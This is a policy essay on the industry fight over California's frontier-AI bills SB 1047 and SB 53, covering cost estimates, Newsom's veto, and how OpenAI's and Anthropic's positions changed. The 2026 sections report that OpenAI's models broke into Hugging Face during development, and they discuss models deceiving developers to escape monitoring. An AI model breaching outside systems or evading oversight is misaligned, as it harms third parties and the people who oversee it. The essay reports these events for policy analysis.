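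In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations or ran very large computing clusters. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies qualified and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total (Federal Register, 2024). In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, divided those hours among 15 companies and got 333 hours each.

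At $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a California cost study that Rinehart cites, 333 hours would cost about $34,000. Industry groups told the department that it had greatly underestimated the work. An executive at a payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company, roughly 17 to 24 times as much. She did not run a frontier developer, so her figure is no more authoritative than the department's. But official estimates of this kind have a poor record. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which Congress's auditors found that one estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

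New York's RAISE Act is a closer comparison because its early version resembled SB 1047. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) described the bill as requiring testing, regular outside audits, incident reports and yearly reviews, with maximum fines half as large as SB 1047's. He estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours each year after that. At the same lawyer's rate, the first year would cost between $108,000 and $283,000, at most 0.3 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run.

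Rinehart got these hours by asking leading chatbots to read the bill and estimate them, so they are rough guesses. He concluded that lawmakers underrate compliance costs, but his highest figure amounts to little more than one full-time employee, which would burden few companies able to train a covered model. New York later removed some of the requirements. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework much like California's.

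In its analysis of the July 2025 version of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported the state's expected costs but did not estimate what developers would pay. The Department of Justice expected to need $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that for eight staff and outside consultants, who would have received reports from all the developers, investigated the developers and brought any lawsuits.

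The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also gives no cost estimate. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* notes that the code describes managing systemic risks as worth "significant investment of time and resources". The article also cites a German government estimate of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards. That estimate is a poor guide to the cost of regulating a frontier model because it covers "high-risk" systems, a separate category for uses such as hiring.

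These estimates mostly cover the cost of documents, meetings and tests. Even the pessimistic ones come to a small share of the cost of a large training run, which supports Anthropic's position on that part of the burden. The estimates leave out the costs of security, delay and the fear of being sued, and OpenAI's prediction could be right only if those costs were large.

### The case for smaller firms and open models

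Venture capitalists and business groups mostly spoke for companies that the bill would not have covered. In a letter to Buffy Wicks on 6 August, NVCA (2024), the American venture capital trade association, argued that compliance is hardest for startups with small teams and would encourage them to relocate. California depends heavily on capital gains taxes, so losing even a few successful startups could hurt its budget.

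NVCA's own numbers weaken the argument. It counted more than 4,200 California AI startups that had raised $159 billion since 2020, an average of about $38 million each for all purposes. A few large companies account for much of that total, so the typical startup raised far less and could not have spent $100 million on computing for one model. The letter also objected to a requirement to rule out any "hazardous capability", wording that lawmakers had removed in June.

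Encina Advisors went further and concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or leave. It acknowledged that the loss was difficult to quantify and did not estimate how many companies would do so. Its figures describe how much California had to lose, such as 32 of the 50 companies on Forbes's list of the most promising private AI companies and $1.86 billion a year in income tax. The tax figure covers 111,259 workers in a broad category of scientific and engineering research, many of whom had nothing to do with AI. The study appeared on 12 August, a week before the amended text.

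Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener accused a16z and Y Combinator of making "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". His side's main reply was that the bill exempted startups by design, and that developers of any size could already be sued for harm their models caused. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues more generally that a law requiring developers to make a written case that a system is safe costs less overall when it covers only a few well-resourced companies that can absorb the expense.

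The exemption does not resolve concerns about open models, which companies publish for anyone to download and adapt. A small company that the law does not cover can still be harmed if a large company stops releasing its models because of the law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) warned Newsom that developers of open models might find the bill impossible to comply with, and that small businesses would lose tools they use to compete with larger ones.

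In August 2024 this was still a future risk. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest open models then available, had been trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well short of the threshold. Its successors might have crossed the threshold, and their developers would then have had to consider how other people could modify the models after release. The bill helped them by excluding downloaded copies from the shutdown duty, and its definition of a "derivative" seems, read literally, to have left out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million. Still, a cautious legal department could have decided that publishing the weights was not worth the risk.

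In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the August amendments added flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design.

### Whether developers would have left

SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can test OpenAI's prediction directly. The nearest substitute is SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. OpenAI has kept releasing models to the public since then, and in August 2026 it asked California to make the law stricter, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. It did hold back GPT-5.6 that summer, but because the federal government wanted time to assess the model.

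This evidence covers only one very large company. Smaller developers, investors and individual engineers may have behaved differently, and people also leave California because of its taxes and housing costs. A broader test could use Encina's figures for 2023 as a baseline, when Bay Area startups received 52.6 percent of the world's venture funding for AI, but any later change in that share could have many causes.

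SB 53 is also a much milder law. It does not require audits, ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, or set fines that grow with the cost of training. If developers had left California over SB 53, OpenAI's prediction about SB 1047 would look strong. OpenAI's decision to stay is only weak evidence against that prediction, because a company may accept a duty to publish its plans and still refuse to release a model under a stricter law.

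The prediction combined two claims, that companies would leave California and that they would withhold models there. The second was more plausible. As Wiener had pointed out, a company could not have escaped the bill by moving its headquarters. Refusing to offer a model in the state might have avoided some compliance costs, and companies sometimes do this. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models in the European Union, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Withholding models from California would have been harder, since many of the leading developers and their early customers are there.

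### "Great cost and delays"

In August 2026, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that stronger security for training and evaluating models had taken "substantial engineering work" and a meaningful amount of computing. The security measures had also caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. SB 1047 would have required serious security before training began, so OpenAI's statement suggests that estimates based on paperwork left out much of the burden.

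OpenAI took on this expense after an accident, though no California law required it. A law mainly adds the cost of proving compliance for a company that would have taken the same precautions anyway, while a company that would have skipped them must pay for the precautions too. Supporters of SB 1047 wanted this effect, because otherwise careful developers compete against rivals who save money by being careless.

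The same effect underlies the objection that safety rules protect large incumbents. OpenAI was asking California to require monitoring and stronger cybersecurity during development, measures it had already begun paying for. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules push costs onto "smaller upstarts" and could give established companies a "moat". He thought the protections might also be necessary.

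OpenAI had used part of this argument a year earlier. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies were "in a better position to bear". He warned that a liability regime could push startups out of California, and compared the danger to that of the state's environmental review law, which critics blame for slowing construction.

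The objection is weaker against SB 1047 than against rules without a threshold. Companies that spent less than $100 million on computing would have paid nothing directly. The bill also called for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster to help researchers and startups, if lawmakers funded the work. The largest companies did not see the bill as an advantage either, since OpenAI and Meta both opposed it.

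Mid-sized developers had more reason to object to the cost. SB 1047's fines rose with the cost of training, but its duties did not, so a company that spent $150 million on a model would have needed much the same audits, records and legal advice as one that spent ten times as much. Under the larger illustrative budget, annual compliance costs would have equaled about 7 percent of the smaller company's training cost and 0.7 percent of the larger one's.

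## The veto, SB 53 and the companies' later positions

Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, 39 days after both companies' August letters. OpenAI got the outcome it wanted, but Newsom rejected its main argument. Two of his reasons for the veto had appeared in Anthropic's letter.

### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that consequences for bad actors must be "severe". He disagreed with Wiener about which models the state should regulate and whether the bill was based on evidence.

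| Newsom's position | Anthropic's letters | OpenAI's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and computing are poor measures of danger | The opposite: Anthropic liked thresholds that spared smaller companies | Absent |
| Rules should depend on how and where a system is used | The opposite: Anthropic wanted the state to focus on catastrophic risk | Partly present: OpenAI wanted states to address specific problems such as bias in hiring |
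| Regulation needs evidence about where AI capabilities are heading | Partly present: the science was too young for detailed rules, but the trend was a reason to act | Absent |
| Regulation must adapt as the technology changes | Present | Absent |
| The bill could hold back innovation | A worry in July that the amendments "greatly reduced" | Present, and central |
| California may act alone if Congress does not | Present | The opposite |

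Newsom's main concern was that a law covering only the largest models would give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. There is good evidence for this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, and its training would have fallen far below SB 1047's threshold. This supports regulating some small models as well, but it does not explain why the state should leave the large ones alone.

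Neither company had argued that small developers could build risky models, but business groups had. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations made this argument to lawmakers and said it had also been their position on SB 1047.

Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how a system was used fits the bill's purpose poorly. Whether a system makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data matters a great deal for software that screens job applicants, but someone planning a biological attack would probably use an ordinary chat window, which nobody would classify as a high-risk setting.

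Newsom wanted evidence in the form of "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Anthropic's August letter had described a trajectory but did not include the results behind it, so he could fairly say that the state lacked the evidence. But SB 1047 would have supplied some of it by requiring developers to record their tests and publish their safety plans.

Amodei and Newsom agreed most clearly on adaptability. Amodei had told Newsom that the best solution was a framework "very adaptable to rapid change in the field", and Newsom wrote that adaptability was "critical" for a technology still in its infancy. Newsom vetoed the amended bill, whereas Amodei thought it was probably worth having and that requiring a plan without dictating its contents was already an adaptable kind of rule.

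Newsom addressed OpenAI's central claim in two sentences. He disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

### Whether the letters influenced him

Both companies had sent Newsom their August letters, but he named neither in the veto message, and no public record shows how much either letter influenced him. He was also under pressure from members of Congress and several organisations that urged a veto, including the Chamber of Commerce, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

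Amodei's letter predicted that the US AI Safety Institute would develop "guidance on national security risks", and Newsom's veto message used the same phrase for work the institute was doing. Someone in Newsom's office may have taken the phrase from the letter, or both men may have used the institute's own vocabulary. Amodei thought a state law could draw on the guidance, while Newsom cited it as an example of the scientific work that should come before such a law.

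Newsom's claim that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies matches a figure in the Encina study on the Chamber's website, but that figure came from a public Forbes list. Such overlaps show only that the arguments were circulating.

Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, a September 2025 news article, attributed the veto to industry pressure. That is plausible, and it would explain why Newsom's stated reasons matched the bill so loosely, but the article gives no direct evidence of his motives. If OpenAI's letter influenced him, it was probably as one more sign of the industry's opposition, since he did not accept its reasoning. Anthropic's letter was easy to set aside because Amodei had not asked him to sign the bill.

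### The working group and the new bill

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to study how the state should regulate. Its leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed the bill. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), on 17 June 2025. The report described its approach as "trust but verify" and did not endorse any particular bill.

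The passages that the Assembly committee quoted from the report recommend several measures:

- Developers should disclose the risks of their models and what they do about them.
- Developers should have to report serious incidents, and users should be able to.
- Whistleblower protection should extend to dangers that break no law.
- Policymakers should be careful about setting thresholds by the size of the company.

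The group also stressed independent evaluation of companies' safety work. According to Transformer, these recommendations mostly resembled the policies Newsom had just vetoed, except that the report did not seriously discuss legal liability.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July he announced new duties for the largest developers, based on the group's recommendations, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Before the final votes, lawmakers weakened the bill to address its opponents' concerns. They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower rules. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law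 Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented it as a set of "commonsense guardrails". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he argued in his signing statement that California had a role to play "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". He had written nearly the same thing in his veto message.

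Newsom did not apply his other objections to SB 53. The new law uses the same computing threshold and reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenue, so it depends on size at least as much as the bill he vetoed. In the law's findings, lawmakers acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day need further legislation. SB 53 is also less adaptable in one respect, because the Department of Technology can only make annual recommendations to the legislature about changing the computing threshold, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency change it. Newsom may have cared less about which companies were covered once the duties were light.

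### SB 53 and Anthropic's July 2024 proposal

The final law resembles the changes Anthropic requested to SB 1047 in July 2024. The table compares those changes with the enacted text, which appears in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and in full in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

| Subject | Anthropic, July 2024 | SB 53 |
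|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety plan | Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million |
| What the plan contains | Up to the company | Up to the company, but it must address ten topics |
| When the state can act before harm | A missing, unpublished or unfollowed plan; false statements about it; imminent catastrophic risk | A missing, unpublished or unfollowed plan; false statements about it or about catastrophic risk; unreported incidents |
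| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Which whistleblowers it protects | Employees, but not contractors | Employees responsible for dealing with safety incidents, but not contractors |
| What they can report | False statements and breaches of the plan | Any violation of the law, and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk |
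| Unredacted documents | Keep for five years | Keep for five years |
| New regulator | None | None; the state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| Liability for a catastrophe | Shared, if a defect in the plan materially contributed | No new rule |

Anthropic's letter had also asked lawmakers to drop SB 1047's rules on uniform pricing, customer checks by cloud companies and perjury, along with its catch-all category of harm. SB 53 contains none of these. The ten topics are broad. For example, a company must describe how it sets danger thresholds and how it uses outside assessors, but the law does not set the thresholds or require outside assessors.

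The last row is the most important, because Anthropic had called shared liability "the core of the proposal". The deterrence model let companies write their own plans in return for that liability, and SB 53 lets them do so without it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe it. Ordinary negligence law still applies, and Transformer suggested that published plans could help courts decide what reasonable care means, but SB 53 does not require courts to use them for this.

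Under Anthropic's proposal, the company with the weak plan would share liability for the loss from the hypothetical $600 million attack on a power grid. SB 53 would not apply, because its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. That excludes a model that helps people carry out a cyberattack, although Amodei had named cyber as one of the two fields where he expected serious misuse.

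SB 53 also gives the state less power to act before harm occurs than Anthropic had been willing to accept. The company would have let the Attorney General act against an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but its enforcement section provides only for penalties, not for a court order to stop the danger.

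### How much of it came from Anthropic

Anthropic's letter may have been one source of these similarities, but there is evidence of several others. The committee's analysis lists SB 1047 itself, the working group's report and the European Union's AI Act as inspirations. The disclosure, reporting and whistleblower rules all correspond to the group's recommendations. The 15-day deadline, which was already in Wiener's July 2025 version, is the most specific match with Anthropic's letter, but the EU's Act sets the same limit for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems. The bill still included contractors that July, a year after Anthropic had asked lawmakers to remove them from SB 1047. Lawmakers removed them only when they were trying to satisfy the bill's opponents. Anthropic had not wanted liability left out, and its omission may have resulted from the report not addressing the subject,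 from the fight over SB 1047, or from both.

Anthropic's practice probably influenced SB 53 more than its letter did. Anthropic wrote the first frontier safety framework in 2023, and other developers followed. In 2025, lawmakers described such frameworks in SB 53's findings as an "industry best practice" that not every company observed consistently, and the law mostly made that practice compulsory.

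### Anthropic after the veto

A month after the veto, Anthropic published an essay on what it called targeted regulation. The company urged governments to act within eighteen months and asked for the same three things Amodei had asked for in his letter: transparency, incentives to make safety plans work, and simple rules. It preferred a federal law, but accepted that states might have to act first if Washington was too slow.

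Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the date of the amended text that the committee analysed. The company repeated that it preferred federal rules and wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also argued that without a law, developers of more powerful models might cut back their safety work and disclosures to keep up with rivals.

Anthropic concluded from SB 1047 that a law should require disclosure and avoid the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". This criticism was harsher than its judgment in August 2024, when Amodei told Newsom that each company would decide the details of its safety plan under the bill, and worried only that the audit rules might become prescriptive in practice. The criticism better fits the July 2024 version of the bill.

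Anthropic also stopped asking for some of what it had called essential. Amodei had told Newsom that transparency needed "harder incentives" behind it, such as liability or insurance. The endorsement mentions neither, and SB 53 does not penalize a company for promising too little in its plan. Anthropic may have decided that a modest law was better than another veto, and it told the committee that it did not expect major legislation to be perfect.

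Anthropic wanted future improvements to SB 53 that would make developers give more detail about their tests and let regulators update the rules. This contrasted with its position in July 2024, when it asked lawmakers to remove from SB 1047 the office that would have updated that bill's rules.

In 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic supported a Massachusetts Senate proposal, putting it at odds with other large technology companies. The proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess their models' catastrophic risks every four months. SB 1047 would have required one audit a year, and Amodei had listed the audit rules among his concerns. The two checks differ, since SB 1047's auditors would have examined compliance with the whole law, but the Massachusetts proposal is still much more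 demanding than anything in SB 53.

Anthropic also has commercial reasons for this position. It already works closely with outside evaluators, so a legal duty would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that does not.

### OpenAI's record on SB 53

OpenAI changed its position later than Anthropic did, and by more. In March 2025, responding to a White House request for ideas for a national AI plan, OpenAI proposed that federal policy override state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* called the proposal bold but unsurprising.

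On 11 August 2025, while lawmakers were considering SB 53, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom. Lehane (2025) did not name the bill, but asked the state to treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements once it had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had a federal agreement and had just announced that it would sign the code, so it would have met California's requirements from the start under this rule.

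Lehane's best argument was that federal agencies can run tests that need classified information, which a state cannot do. But the federal agreements were voluntary, and Transformer pointed out that the code did not require companies to publish their safety frameworks in full. If signing either had counted as compliance, Californians would have lost the public disclosure that was SB 53's main purpose.

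The final law contains a much narrower version of the idea, which applies only to incident reports and does not cover European rules. The state may designate a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer can then follow the federal rule instead. A developer that chooses the federal rule and then fails to meet it breaks California's law.

The committee's analysis of 11 September 2025 did not list OpenAI as a supporter or an opponent. Transformer reported that technology companies were raising their objections mostly in private, in Wiener's office, and that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democratic Party over the previous year. It did not report what the lobbyists had told lawmakers about SB 53.

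A year later, Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company did not support the bill until after Newsom had signed it. Both statements can be true, because "has supported" gives no date, but a reader would naturally take it to mean that OpenAI had helped the bill pass. The headline's "fought" fits SB 1047 but is too strong for SB 53, where the public record shows that OpenAI sought an exemption that would have removed most of the law's effect on the company.

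### The requests of 2026

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

The incident had not triggered SB 53 because it did not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. Data theft alone does not count. In 2025 lawmakers had narrowed some of these definitions to incidents that cause actual harm, so the concessions to the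 bill's opponents may have helped keep the breach outside the law.

OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act on it. On 9 September it endorsed four other California bills that had already passed and were on their way to Newsom:

- SB 813, a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks
- AB 1405, standards and registration for AI auditors
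- SB 1119, protections for children who use companion chatbots
- AB 1864, a duty on companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards

Lehane wrote that until Congress acts, states should "move to fill the vacuum and raise the bar", a position close to Wiener's reply to OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI still wants a federal law, but it now thinks states with similar rules could create a national baseline for Congress to adopt, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

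### Learning or strategy

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four bills in the past and had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". The Hugging Face breach and the company's assessment of its Astra model support his explanation. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in the same article called the breakouts a wake-up call. The August request dealt with the failure that had just embarrassed OpenAI, and it would have bound OpenAI as much as anyone. Congress had also not passed the federal law that OpenAI had told California to wait for.

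Critics think the change is mostly tactical. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, suspected in 2025 that the aim was to "make the number of bills go down". In 2026 he wrote that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race while "fighting commonsense guardrails", and noted that some of those now asking for regulation had wanted to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation Encode had campaigned for SB 53, found OpenAI's statement about supporting the bill "a little funny" given its conduct at the time, but he welcomed its request to cover models before release. The journalist Pranav Dixit suggested that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

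The timing of the endorsements favours the critics. OpenAI backed SB 53 after Newsom had signed it and the four bills after lawmakers had passed them, too late to affect the votes. Two of the four regulate auditors and assessors, and another regulates DNA suppliers, so only the chatbot bill puts direct duties on a product like ChatGPT. Supporting moderate state laws also gives Congress a model for a federal law that would override the stricter ones. The August request is better evidence of a real change of mind, because OpenAI made it before anything had been decided and proposed a duty it would have to meet itself.

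The two explanations are compatible, since a company can become convinced of a danger and still prefer the rules that suit it best. The Massachusetts proposal is a harder test because the bill would be expensive for OpenAI. Lehane wrote in September that the company had supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation, while The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about evaluations every four months. OpenAI may have changed its position between the two accounts, or it may accept the audits but object to three a year.
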